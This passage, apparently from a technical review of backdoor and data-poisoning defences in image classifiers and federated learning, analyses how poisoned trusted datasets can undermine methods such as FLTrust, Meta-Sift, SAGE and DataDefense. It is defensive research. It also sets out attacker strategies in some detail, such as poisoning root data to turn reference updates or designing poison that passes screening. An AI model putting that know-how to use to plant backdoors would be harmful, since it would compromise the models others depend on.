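The frequency detector looks for poisoned images in a training set. Triggers tend to add sharp, unnatural detail, which frequency analysis reveals. The detector learns to recognise this detail by comparing the base images with copies that carry artificial triggers. If a base image is already poisoned, the detector learns to treat the attacker's trigger as normal.

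MNTD checks whole models for backdoors. It trains many small models on the base set, adding its own triggers to the data for some of them, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. If the base set already contains the attacker's trigger, the supposedly clean models may learn the backdoor too.

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU repair a model that has already learned a backdoor. Both find a pattern that causes wrong answers, add it to some of the base images and train the model further with the correct labels, so that the model unlearns the link between the pattern and the wrong answers. A poisoned base image has the real trigger and the attacker's label, so training on it strengthens that link again.

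MW-Net trains a model on data that include wrong labels. It weights each training example according to its loss and adjusts the weighting so that the model does well on the base set. Wrong labels in the base set therefore bias the weighting.

In the table, AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The baseline for the two detectors is guessing, and the baseline for the other three methods is no defence.

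| Defence | Measure | Baseline | Clean base set | Contamination | Contaminated base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUC | 50% | 99.92% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate | 97.4% | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate | 97.4% | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
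| MW-Net | Accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

A single poisoned image in the trusted set was enough to disable the frequency detector, probably because every poisoned image carried the same trigger, so a classifier that accepted one accepted nearly all of them. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as worse than guessing. The detector did catch a smaller share of the poisoned images than the half that guessing would catch, but this measure ignores false alarms, and guessing would also discard half the clean images.

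I-BAU failed worse than Neural Cleanse, even with about a quarter as many poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to I-BAU putting its pattern on fewer base images, which the poisoned images can outweigh more easily.

In summary, they say that performance deteriorates dramatically when less than 1% of the base set is poisoned. Only the I-BAU test fits this description. The frequency detector and MNTD had exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse had 3% and MW-Net had 20%. Each defence also has only one result with a poisoned base set, so the experiment does not show whether the damage grows steadily or starts suddenly at some level.

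### How clean is clean enough?

These levels are easier to interpret when compared with an unchecked base set. In the MW-Net test, 20% of the training labels were wrong, so a random sample of 100 training examples would have about 20 wrong labels. The contaminated base set was therefore no cleaner than the data it was supposed to correct. MW-Net still kept more than half of its benefit, with an accuracy of 82%, compared with 70% with no defence and 91% with a clean base set.

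I-BAU needed much cleaner data. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images, so an unchecked sample of 1,000 would have contained about 50 poisoned ones. A defender who removed 84% of those, leaving 8, would still have lost about four-fifths of the defence's benefit.

The frequency detector leaves almost no room for error. For a 95% chance that a base set of 100 contains no poisoned image, at most about one in 2,000 of the images that pass the defender's checks can be poisoned. For a base set of 1,000, the limit is about one in 20,000. A larger set is more likely to contain at least one poisoned image, although each one makes up a smaller share of the set.

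### How one example can turn a reference update

None of the five defences computes a reference update, but light contamination could also matter for FLTrust because its reference depends on the average of the root examples' gradients. An example with a large gradient shifts that average more than one with a small gradient.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1% of the root examples are poisoned and that their gradients are 50 times as long as the clean average and at right angles to it. If the clean average has length 1, the reference has a component of 0.99 in the clean direction and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 in the poisoned direction, which turns it about 27 degrees from the clean average.

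A ratio of 50 is plausible late in training. If a two-class model gives the true answer a probability of 98%, mislabelling an example makes its gradient 49 times as long, because the length is proportional to 0.98 instead of 0.02. The right angle represents a trigger, which clean examples train the model neither to learn nor to ignore.

The 27-degree turn matters because the gap between honest and malicious trust scores can be narrow even with a clean root dataset, as in the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis. If honest updates score 0.4 and have no component in the poisoned direction, the turn lowers their score to 0.36. It raises the score of an attacker's update that points exactly in the poisoned direction from 0 to 0.45. If a fifth of the clients send that update, their share of the weight rises from 0 to 24%.

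FLTrust doesn't add the reference to the average of client updates, so the poison does little unless some clients also send updates in its direction. As with skew, a trial run without an attack might reveal nothing. If no client teaches the model the backdoor, the model never learns to fit the poisoned root examples, so their gradients stay large. The average gradient of the clean examples usually shrinks as the model improves. Once that average has halved, the same poison turns the reference by 45 degrees.

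In real training, the effect would vary more from round to round. In the digit experiments by Cao and colleagues, the server computed each reference from a random batch of 32 of its 100 root examples. One poisoned example would be missing from about two-thirds of the rounds. In the others, it would make up 3.1% of the batch and, with the same gradient, turn the reference by 58 degrees.

Collecting more root data helps only if the number of poisoned examples stays the same. One poisoned example in 1,000 turns the reference by about 3 degrees, but ten in 1,000 turn it by 27 degrees, just as one in 100 does. The server could instead limit the length of each example's gradient. A limit of five times the clean average would reduce the turn at 1% contamination to about 3 degrees. But genuine examples of rare classes also tend to have long gradients, because the model has not learned them well,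 so the limit would make the reference less representative.

BR-DRAG is more exposed than FLTrust because it mixes the reference into every update, so the poison can reach the model without any malicious clients. FLTrust can have a similar weakness in the version that Perifanis and Pavlidis used, where the server applies its own update if every client scores zero.

### Poison in a validation set

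A poisoned validation set can make a backdoored model look better than an honest one. Suppose both models have an average loss of 0.05 on clean examples, and 1% of the validation examples carry the trigger and the attacker's label. If the honest model gives that label a probability of 0.1%, its loss on each of those examples is 6.9, which raises its measured average to about 0.12. The backdoored model predicts the attacker's label, so its measured loss stays near 0.05. FedGreed, which starts from the client model with the lowest loss, would start from the backdoored one.

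A test based on accuracy would be less sensitive, because the honest model's accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. That could still reverse a close ranking.

The harm comes from the labels, because triggered inputs with correct labels would improve the test. *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) provides evidence of this in federated systems that detect network intrusions. Its method, RepGuard, scores each client's model on root data by its accuracy and by how closely its internal features and answers match those of a model the server trained. In one variant, the server also added the attacker's exact trigger to root examples and penalised models that switched to the attacker's answer, which reduced the attack success rate from 49% to 12%. Tusar and Sazid treat this variant only as an upper bound, since a real server would not know the trigger. If the same inputs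 had the attacker's labels, the accuracy part of the score would favour backdoored clients.

### Random errors and chosen poison

The same number of bad examples can do very different amounts of harm. If 20 of 100 images in ten equal classes have random wrong labels, a typical class still has about eight correct labels and two wrong ones. The correct label is still the most common one in every class, which may be why MW-Net performed fairly well. An attacker could instead mislabel all 20 images in two classes, leaving no correct examples of either.

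The overall contamination rate is a poor guide to targeted attacks. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave their server 100 sketches from each of ten classes. If an attacker relabelled 60 of the circles as doughnuts, 60% of the circles would be mislabelled but only 6% of the whole set.

Random corruption also turns the reference less than a deliberate attack does, because random gradients partly cancel. Suppose 5% of a 3,000-example root dataset, or 150 examples, have gradients 50 times as long as the clean average. If their directions are random, the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, and the reference turns by about 12 degrees. If an attacker makes them all point the same way, at right angles to the clean average, the reference turns by about 69 degrees.

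Poison can also be harder to find than ordinary mistakes. A second person checking the labels will catch many random errors, but some attacks alter the images slightly and keep the correct labels. Zeng and colleagues found that people were little better than chance at picking out clean images under such attacks.

### What federated learning experiments have tested

Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may not be robust if its root dataset is poisoned, which could happen if the data come from the internet or an insider tampers with them. They argue that because FLTrust needs only a small root dataset, a company can have its own employees produce and label the examples at little cost. They give the example of Google, which had employees type on its phone keyboard to create such data.

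This addresses the risk from internet data well, but not the risk from an insider, who may be one of those employees. A small dataset is easier to check, but each error matters more, since one bad example in 100 is 1% of the data. Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, dividing the root dataset into parts with different levels of trust and giving the most trusted parts the most influence. The server would still need a sound basis for assigning those levels.

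Direct tests of contaminated root data are rare. The clearest is in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, which tests BR-DRAG with noise added to up to 10% of the root images, in steps of 2.5%. The paper attributes BR-DRAG's tolerance of this noise to the way it corrects misaligned updates. That explanation is incomplete, because BR-DRAG corrects updates towards a reference computed from the root data, which the noise also affects.

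A simpler explanation is that random noise does less harm than coordinated poison. As the calculation for 3,000 examples shows, a server can tolerate 5% random corruption and still fail with the same amount of coordinated poison. The method also screens the root data for wrong labels and outliers. This may work well against noise, but an attacker could design examples to pass the screening.

The server data in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* was partly mislabelled but also had other faults, so the results do not show the effect of contamination alone.

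Other recent studies vary the root dataset but keep it free of poison. Tusar and Sazid used at least 1,024 root examples and kept them separate from the clients' data. They criticise earlier evaluations, including a previous version of their own, for drawing the root set from the client pool. In their tests of RepGuard, which mixes the server's own update into the final result, removing this step raised the attack success rate from 49% to 71%, although results varied widely between runs. The step contributed most to RepGuard's protection, but it would also let poisoned root data affect the model directly.

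*Defending the Edge* (2025) describes FeRA, a defence that needs much less from its root data. FeRA feeds root images to each client's model and measures how the model's internal features differ from those of the shared model. It does not use the images' labels, so label errors cannot affect it. The images can also come from outside the task. When the server of a CIFAR-10 model used 64 images from CIFAR-100, which shows different objects, the attack success rate rose only from 1.35% to 3.64%, and accuracy fell from 87.3% to 84.5%. A server could therefore choose images that an attacker had no reason to poison.

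Triggered images in the trusted set might still mislead FeRA. It treats unusually small variation in these feature changes as a sign of a backdoor, but a backdoored model is likely to differ most from the shared one on triggered images. A few of them could therefore increase the variation and make a malicious client look normal. FeRA also assumes that most clients are honest, because it compares each client with the others in the round.

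None of these experiments used root data that an attacker had designed to help malicious clients. A useful test would put the same trigger in the root data and the malicious clients' data, add poisoned root examples one at a time, and report the clients' trust scores and the attack success rate. Without such a test, there is no good estimate of how many poisoned root examples FLTrust can tolerate.

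### How contamination differs from skew

There is better evidence about skewed trusted data than about poisoned trusted data. FLTrust was tested with biased trusted data, and *FedGraM* (2025) reports that another defence using server-held data remained robust against some attacks when half or more of the classes were missing from that data. These results do not carry over to poisoned data, because an overrepresented example still has a correct label and its gradient still helps the model learn its class.

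Suppose, as a simplified case, that a root dataset of 100 examples has ten classes whose gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Replacing 30 examples to raise one class from 10% to 40% of the dataset turns the reference by 45 degrees. If the poisoned gradients are 50 times as long as the clean average, two examples are enough for the same turn.

The direction in which the reference turns matters as well as how far it turns. In the skewed case, the reference still has a positive component for every class, so an honest client with data from any one class keeps a positive trust score. Its cosine with the reference is 0.89 if it holds the overrepresented class and 0.15 if it holds one of the others. Poison can turn the reference towards something no honest client is training for, so the added trust goes only to attackers. This difference may partly explain why FLTrust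 withstood a fairly large skew, and it means a 45-degree turn caused by poison could be much more harmful than one caused by skew.

Skew and false labels can also make each other worse. If a root dataset of 100 digits has only two examples of some digit, mislabelling one of them corrupts only 1% of the whole set but half of the server's examples of that digit.

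## Selecting a clean set from untrusted data

The defences described so far all start with a trusted set that somebody has supplied. A developer who trains only on web pages or purchased data may not have one and must then find clean examples in the contaminated data. Zeng and colleagues call this the data sifting problem.

A good method for choosing a base set can be very selective, because missing clean examples does almost no harm. It needs high precision (the share of selected examples that are clean) more than high recall (the share of all clean examples that are selected). Suppose a training set has 45,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones, and the developer needs a base set of 1,000. If a method selects just 1,000 images and all are clean, its recall is only about 2%, but the base set has no poisoned images. A method that keeps all 45,000 clean images and 450 poisoned ones has a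 recall of 100% and a precision of 99%, yet a random 1,000 of the images it keeps would include about ten poisoned ones. In the contamination experiment, eight were enough to undo most of I-BAU's benefit.

### How outlier detectors and people did

Zeng and colleagues first tried five existing methods for scoring how unusual a training example is. The scores are based on distance from the class's average image, distance from a typical image reconstructed from a trained model, the main direction of variation in the model's internal features, the loss early in training, and each example's influence on its own loss. For each method, they kept the 100 least unusual images in each CIFAR-10 class.

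Across 12 attacks, only one of the 60 combinations of method and attack gave a completely clean set, and 25 did worse than random selection. (The table has at least one error, because one entry implies that 147% of the chosen images were poisoned.) The worst case involved Narcissus, a backdoor attack that adds a faint pattern, the trigger, to correctly labelled images. The method based on reconstructed images chose 100 images from the attacked class, all of them poisoned. A model that has learned the backdoor treats the trigger as strong evidence of the class, so its representation of a typical image may well contain the trigger.

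They then tested people on 16 attacks. For each attack, they gave three professional annotators 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The 48 annotators came from three data-labelling companies, and each worked on only one attack. The annotators saw every image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

| What the attack changes | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed |
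|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Images and labels | 10 | 10.8% |
| Images only | 5 | over 86% |

The annotators were close to chance on attacks that leave the labels correct, since flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90% of the poisoned ones. They also flagged 9.1% of the clean images.

Even the better results fall short of what the defences need. Against attacks that change both images and labels, an annotator would approve about 11 of the 100 poisoned images and about 818 clean ones, so 1.3% of the approved images would be poisoned. Keeping only images that all three annotators approve would reduce this to about 0.02% if their mistakes were independent, but they probably are not, because some images are harder than others. Against attacks that change only the images, almost 9% of the images kept under the same rule would still be poisoned. People might do better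 with larger images than those in CIFAR-10, which are only 32 pixels wide, but Zeng and colleagues leave that question open.

### How Meta-Sift works

Zeng and colleagues' Meta-Sift assumes that poisoning shifts the distribution of the data, so a model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones. It looks for the split of the data that gives the highest loss when a model is trained on one part and tested on the other.

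Suppose 100 images are labelled "dog" but 20 of them show cats. A model trained on the 80 real dogs has a high loss on the 20 cats. If the images are instead split so that both parts contain some cats, a model trained on one part learns to classify cats as dogs, and its loss on the other part is lower.

Let *B* be the training part and *L*(θ, *z*) the loss of a model with parameters θ on example *z*. Meta-Sift seeks the *B* that maximises

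Σ *L*(θ(*B*), *z*), summed over all *z* outside *B*

where θ(*B*) is the model that minimises the total loss on *B*. The training part must hold at least half of the data and equally many examples of each class.

The size condition is essential because the reverse split also gives a high loss. A model trained on the 20 cats labelled as dogs will do badly on the 80 real dogs. Meta-Sift can decide which part to keep only by assuming that most examples are clean. In the theory of semi-verified learning, a learner without verified points fails because of the same symmetry.

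Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight *v_i* between 0 and 1 in place of a yes-or-no choice. It then maximises

Σ (1 − *v_i*) · *L*(θ(*v*), *z_i*)

where θ(*v*) minimises Σ *v_i* · *L*(θ, *z_i*). A small network computes each weight from the example's loss. It has about 100 nodes, so there is much less to adjust than with a separate weight for each of 50,000 images. The procedure is as follows:

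1. Train a model on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Go through the data once more in small batches. For each batch, make a trial update of the model, adjust the weighting network to raise the loss on low-weight examples, and then update the model with the new weights.
3. Repeat both passes with different random seeds to get five pairs of a model and a weighting network.
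4. Make five copies of the dataset with random cropping, rotation, flipping and blurring, and let each pair weight the images in one copy.
5. Average the five weights of each image and keep the images with the highest averages in each class.

The procedure starts with all weights at 1 and stops after one pass. This leaves most examples with high weights, but it doesn't directly enforce the size condition.

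### Meta-Sift's results and what they depend on

Every set of 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected was completely clean, both for all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and in similar tests on traffic signs, faces and parts of ImageNet. Zeng and colleagues then ran existing defences with these sets. The table compares how those defences performed against BadNets with the selected sets and with a random sample of the contaminated training data.

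| Defence | Measure | Random sample | Clean set | Meta-Sift's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 44.9% | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| MNTD | AUC | 47.3% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success rate | 62.7% | 18.8% | 16.4% |
| I-BAU | Attack success rate | 96.6% | 12.6% | 10.7% |

Three of the four did slightly better with Meta-Sift's set than with a clean one. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift tends to select consistent, robust images, because an image must keep its high weight through random alterations to be selected. If so, the set is clean but not representative, which seems harmless for repairing a backdoored model. It could matter more in a root dataset, where a shortage of unusual examples would lower the trust scores of honest clients with unusual data.

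Meta-Sift depends heavily on the random alterations. In a test with BadNets, it could select about 5,170 images before including a poisoned one, but only about 280 without the alterations. So the method also assumes that cropping or blurring affects poisoned images more than clean ones.

Meta-Sift needs a clean majority in every class. It still selected completely clean sets when 40% of the examples were poisoned, but at 50%, between 12% and 32% of the images it selected from the attacked classes were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues consider such attacks impractical and point out that an attacker would have to control 200 million image-text pairs to poison half the data behind CLIP, a widely used image model. But a rare class may have only a hundred examples, and an attacker could match that number by adding a hundred poisoned ones, however large the whole dataset is.

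Meta-Sift therefore removes the need for a trusted supplier and puts its trust in numbers, much as Krum and the median do with clients.

### Attacks and tests that strain the premise

Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat their own method, Meta-Sift, by adding noise to poisoned images so that a model trained on clean data would have a low loss on them. The average loss on those images fell from 5.1 to 0.0015, yet Meta-Sift still selected none of them. This result is more reassuring for BadNets, which still succeeded 89% of the time, than for Narcissus. The noise cut Narcissus's success rate from 100% to 6%, so there was little left to detect.

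The BadNets result is also puzzling, because a clean model had almost no loss on the poisoned images, so they no longer met the premise. Perhaps the noise worked only on the model the attacker had used, or the random alterations destroyed it. Either way, the premise alone doesn't explain why Meta-Sift worked.

Poisoned data can also look like ordinary variation. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A model trained only on cats without hats would probably still recognise a cat in a hat, so its loss on the poisoned images could be low. Neither study ran Meta-Sift on this attack.

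Some triggers work without poisoning. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues argue from such cases that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. For their detector, they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, the one for which each additional example changes the model's predictions most.

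Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge in *Secure Transfer Learning*. They tested Meta-Sift where a developer takes a ready-made image model and trains only its last few layers. Meta-Sift failed against simple attacks, including BadNets, which it had handled well when the whole model was trainable. They found that when most of the model is fixed, clean and poisoned images blend together in its internal features, and neither kind is consistently easier to learn.

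Their alternative keeps an image only if it belongs to the largest cluster of its class in every layer they examine. It then ranks the remaining images by how many neighbours of the same class they keep from layer to layer. The top 1% of each class was clean in 212 of 225 tests. When Zhang and colleagues expanded these selections to 20% of the data, no more than about 0.35% of the images in the expanded sets were poisoned. The method doesn't rely on Meta-Sift's assumption about loss, but it also assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in each class.

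*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) selects the most informative training examples, on the reasoning that they mostly serve the main task and not the backdoor. It avoids a clean reference set because building one requires manual checking. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that defences could do better with a subset separated from poisoned data than with a known-clean 5% of the training data. The developer then has to trust CLIP, which was itself trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

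### SAGE and the value of known poison

Careful inspection of training data may turn up poisoned examples as well as clean ones. Most defences discard the poisoned examples, but *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses them as evidence. Its standard set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 verified examples: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images.

SAGE compares every other training image with these 22. A feature extractor, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, makes the comparison possible. For an image *x*, the estimated probability of poisoning is

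*p*(*x*) = Σ *g_j* · exp(τ · sim(*x*, *j*)) / Σ exp(τ · sim(*x*, *j*))

where both sums run over the verified examples, *g_j* is 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean ones, and sim is the cosine similarity of the features. A larger τ gives the most similar examples more influence. SAGE removes the image if *p*(*x*) is at least 0.5. It fits nothing to the 22 examples, so it can't overfit them.

For example, let τ be 13, and suppose an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both verified poisons, 0.7 to the two clean images of its class, and 0.2 to the other 18. Its estimated probability of being poisoned is 0.78, so SAGE removes it. If τ is 3.5, the 18 distant images count for much more, which lowers the probability to 0.36, and SAGE keeps the image. The paper reports learned τ values of about 13 and 3.5 for what appear to be the same settings.

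All seven attacks in the tests leave labels correct, which is where human annotators do worst. The first three aim to make the model misclassify one particular image. The other four are backdoors. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | No defence | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 15–35% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient Matching | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus | 91% | 13% |
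| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 34% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 46% |

Against the first three attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and removed no more than 2% of the training data. It was less effective against the backdoors, and one that succeeds 46% of the time still works. However, the only defence that did better on the three "Wicked" attacks reduced the model's accuracy to between 46% and 55%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images and reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 30% to 10%.

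Han and colleagues also ran Meta-Sift, but as a filter that discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. It caught at most 21% of the poison. This is weak evidence about how well Meta-Sift does its intended job of selecting a small number of images from the top of the ranking, because a method can have excellent precision there and still leave poison scattered through the rest.

The spread of verified clean images over the classes mattered more than their number. With clean images from every class, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images in this comparison. With clean images drawn at random, it removed 1,500 to 2,200. (The main results imply somewhat more wrong removals with balanced classes, about 350 to 510 for the same attacks.)

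The formula suggests why. A clean image from the attacked class might have a similarity of 0.8 to the two verified clean images of that class, 0.7 to the poisons, and 0.2 to everything else. Its probability is then 0.21, and SAGE keeps it. If the verified set contained no clean image of that class, the probability would be 0.99, because the poisons would be the only verified images that resembled it. A random draw of 20 images leaves out any given class about 12% of the time.

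### What SAGE still takes on trust

In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the training data were poisoned, so an inspector who made no mistakes would need to examine about 200 random images to find those two poisoned ones. The annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study caught at most about 14% of such poison. At that rate, they would need to examine about 1,400 images to find two, and would wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. SAGE therefore needs a much better verifier, and Han and colleagues have a forensic expert in mind.

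They did not test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the clean part of the verified set. In an idealised case where all poisoned images are equally similar to one another and to little else, one such mistake would lower the estimated probability that a poisoned image is poisoned from nearly 1 to about two-thirds, and SAGE would still work. Two mistakes would lower it to just below 0.5, so SAGE would keep all the poisoned images.

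The verified poisons must also resemble the other poisoned images. An attacker could make the poisoned images more varied, though this would make them somewhat less effective. A second attack might also go unnoticed if none of its poisons had been verified. Han and colleagues call more varied poison the most fundamental threat to SAGE and leave it for future work.

The feature extractor must also be trustworthy. It was trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of about 50,000 labelled photographs that the attacks had not touched. SAGE therefore uses 22 verified examples plus a large, clean dataset of similar images. Such datasets are easy to get for ordinary photographs. Han and colleagues warn that performance may decline on medical images, for which a developer might have to find another trustworthy collection.

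### DataDefense and anticipated attacks

A federated server never sees the clients' data, so it can't select a clean set from them. *A Data-Driven Defense against Edge-case Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Purohit, Das and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the server its own set of mixed clean and poisoned data. The method, DataDefense, targets edge-case backdoors, which use rare natural inputs instead of an artificial trigger. In the paper's main example, the attacker wants the model to classify aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks. A clean validation set would rarely include such a plane.

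The server's defence set has 500 examples. In the experiments, 400 came from normal training data and 100 from the attacker's own collection, with the attacker's labels. The server knows that 100 particular examples are clean and has to work out the rest. In each round, DataDefense

1. ranks the defence examples with a detector network and treats the top 20% as poisoned,
2. measures each client model's loss on the apparently clean examples, its loss on the apparently poisoned ones, and its distance from the current shared model,
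3. turns these three numbers into weights for the clients and averages their updates, and
4. adjusts the weighting so that the new shared model gives the right answers on the clean examples and avoids the attacker's answers on the others.

The detector learns from the shared model to rank an example as more suspicious if that model gives its label a probability of 2% than if it gives 98%. This works only while the shared model is sound. Once the model has learned the backdoor, it gives the attacker's labels a high probability, so the detector starts to rank poisoned examples as clean. In the experiments, training began from a model that already worked reasonably well, and one attacker took part in every tenth round.

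| Task | No defence | Best other defence | DataDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest planes labelled as trucks | 65.8% | 27.9% | 15.3% |
| Cars with a colour patch labelled as birds | 97.5% | 11.7% | 2.0% |
| Unusual handwritten sevens labelled as ones | 93.0% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Positive tweets about one film director labelled as negative | 100% | 29.6% | 3.9% |

These figures are attack success rates. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed close to that of plain averaging. Purohit and colleagues did not compare DataDefense with FLTrust or any other method that uses trusted data at the server, so the defences they tested it against used far less information.

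The success rate of the colour-patch attack stayed between 2% and 4% even when up to 15% of the examples marked clean were wrongly marked. The marked examples have only a small role, helping the detector learn the normal task, so DataDefense depends on them much less than I-BAU depends on its base set.

The method depends more on knowing the attack. The success rate of the attack using Southwest planes fell to 3.1% when half of the defence set came from the attacker's collection, compared with 20.1% when only 1% did. The server also has to guess how much of its set is poisoned. In the colour-patch test, treating 30% as poisoned when the true share was 20% raised the attack's success rate from 2.0% to 11.2%. Purohit and colleagues suggest trying several values and choosing the one with the lowest success rate, but a server can measure that rate only if it already has examples of the attack.

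Purohit and colleagues argue that administrators can often foresee an attack. Before an election, for example, someone might try to make an image model label a politician as a monkey, and the administrator could add pictures of that politician to the defence set. The defence therefore depends on the administrator's foresight and on the detector's feature encoder, which they assume the attack can't corrupt. In their experiments, the server had examples from the attacker's own collection, a much better guess than a real administrator is likely to make. They leave poisoned examples that differ from the attacker's to future work, so it is unknown how close the administrator's guess has to be.

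## Where the server's data comes from and what can be checked

Most experiments take the server's data from the same benchmark as the clients' data, which leaves open where a real server would get it. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* assumes a "vetted" root dataset, and other papers require a "clean" one. Those words describe the result of a check, but a developer also needs to know where the examples came from, who could alter them, and how they were selected and labelled. Each possible source puts different properties of the trusted set at risk.

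### Examples that employees make

To show that staff can produce a root dataset, Cao and colleagues give the example of Google employees typing on Gboard, the company's phone keyboard, for next-word prediction. The page they cite, McMahan and Ramage's *Federated Learning* (2017), does not support this. It mentions neither employees typing nor a root dataset, and the Gboard feature it describes is search suggestions. McMahan and Ramage also write that federated learning requires developers to evaluate models "with no direct access to or labeling of raw data". Google may have collected such data without saying so publicly, but the example is not evidence that any company runs a defence this way.

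The closest thing on Google's public pages is a request for volunteers to type prompted words by sliding a finger across the keyboard. Google records the finger's path and the word they submit. Because Google chooses the words, it knows the correct label in advance, but the data can only show how people move their fingers, not what they would write.

Data made by staff involve a similar trade-off, with stronger integrity but weaker representativeness. The company knows who made each example and can have a colleague check it, so the main threat to integrity is insiders. Employees may write digits much as everyone else does, but their messages are unlikely to resemble those of a keyboard app's users around the world, especially when they know the company will read them.

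### Data that users agree to share

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes the data that Google actually held on its servers for next-word prediction. They were snippets of text from US users who had agreed to share them while typing in Google's apps. Google removed identifying details and cut the text into short phrases, and still had about 7.5 billion sentences for training. Even so, the snippets came from a different mix of apps than the text on users' phones. (A dash means that the paper does not list the category.)

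| Type of app | Snippets on the server | Text on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 66% |
| Web input | 35% | 5% |
| Social media | – | 16% |
| Long-form text | 5% | – |
| Other | – | 12% |

The mismatch was large enough to hide a difference between two models. Google trained one on the snippets and the other by federated learning. On 25,000 sentences from the server, the first predicted the next word correctly 16.5% of the time and the second 16.4%. On the text stored on phones, the figures were 15.0% and 15.8%, and the federated model also did slightly better in live use. Validation on the snippets would therefore not have shown that the federated model was better for users.

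People who agree to share data may also differ from those who don't. With Gboard's voice typing, for example, users can donate recordings of their speech for training on Google's servers, while federated learning is on unless they switch it off, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*. The donors are therefore a self-selected subset of the people the shared model serves. Google keeps donated snippets for no more than 18 months, so a server that relied on them would have to keep collecting new ones.

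Integrity is also harder to guarantee with volunteers than with staff. Anyone who can join as a client can probably also volunteer data, so an attacker can try to influence both the updates and the data the server uses to judge them. If 1% of volunteers are malicious and the server takes one example from each of 100 volunteers, there is a 63% chance that at least one example comes from an attacker.

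### Data kept from an earlier training stage

A developer that trained a model centrally before turning to federated learning can keep some of the training data as a root dataset. Clients who join later can't alter it. But if an attacker poisoned the earlier stage, both the model and the root dataset may contain the same backdoor, in which case comparing them would not reveal it.

Data retained from an earlier stage also represent that stage's population. In the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the clients' drawings were deliberately different from the root images. They were the drawings with the highest loss under the existing model, selected from a large pool. This difference may help explain why honest clients' trust scores averaged only about 0.4.

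Perifanis and Pavlidis recorded which images each part of their experiment used. Their record shows that about 80% of the images for evaluating the federated models had been in the original model's training data, because a later program had split the collection again with a different random seed. They drew the 1,000 root images from the other part of that new split, so the original model had probably trained on about 800 of them. Because a model usually has a low loss on examples it has seen, those images would have small gradients and contribute less to the reference update than their number suggests.

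The record also shows that the sketches come from a source nobody controlled, the online game Quick, Draw!, in which members of the public draw whatever the game asks for.

### Standard benchmarks

Public benchmarks are convenient because they come already labelled. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many of those labels are wrong in ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a model's predictions, and human reviewers checked them, or a sample where there were too many. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for the MNIST digits and 0.54% for CIFAR-10 to nearly 6% for ImageNet and about 10% for Quick, Draw!. The true rates may be higher, because the reviewers checked only flagged examples.

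The ten sketch classes that Perifanis and Pavlidis used are probably much cleaner than Quick, Draw! as a whole, since their centrally trained model agreed with 97.5% of the test labels. But even CIFAR-10's low error rate matters if a defence requires every label to be correct, because a random root dataset of 100 CIFAR-10 images has about a 42% chance of containing at least one wrong label. Most of these errors are accidental, though, and so less harmful than deliberate poisoning.

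Independence is a bigger problem because every client receives the current model, so an attacker who knows the root examples can calculate roughly what reference update the server will compute. Cao and colleagues assumed the attacker had this knowledge when they designed their attack against FLTrust. The assumption is realistic when a server uses a well-known benchmark as its root dataset.

### Images and text from the open web

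Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with a caption for each image. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can exploit this delay even when the maintainer has done nothing wrong. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve new images from the old addresses, while the captions stay the same.

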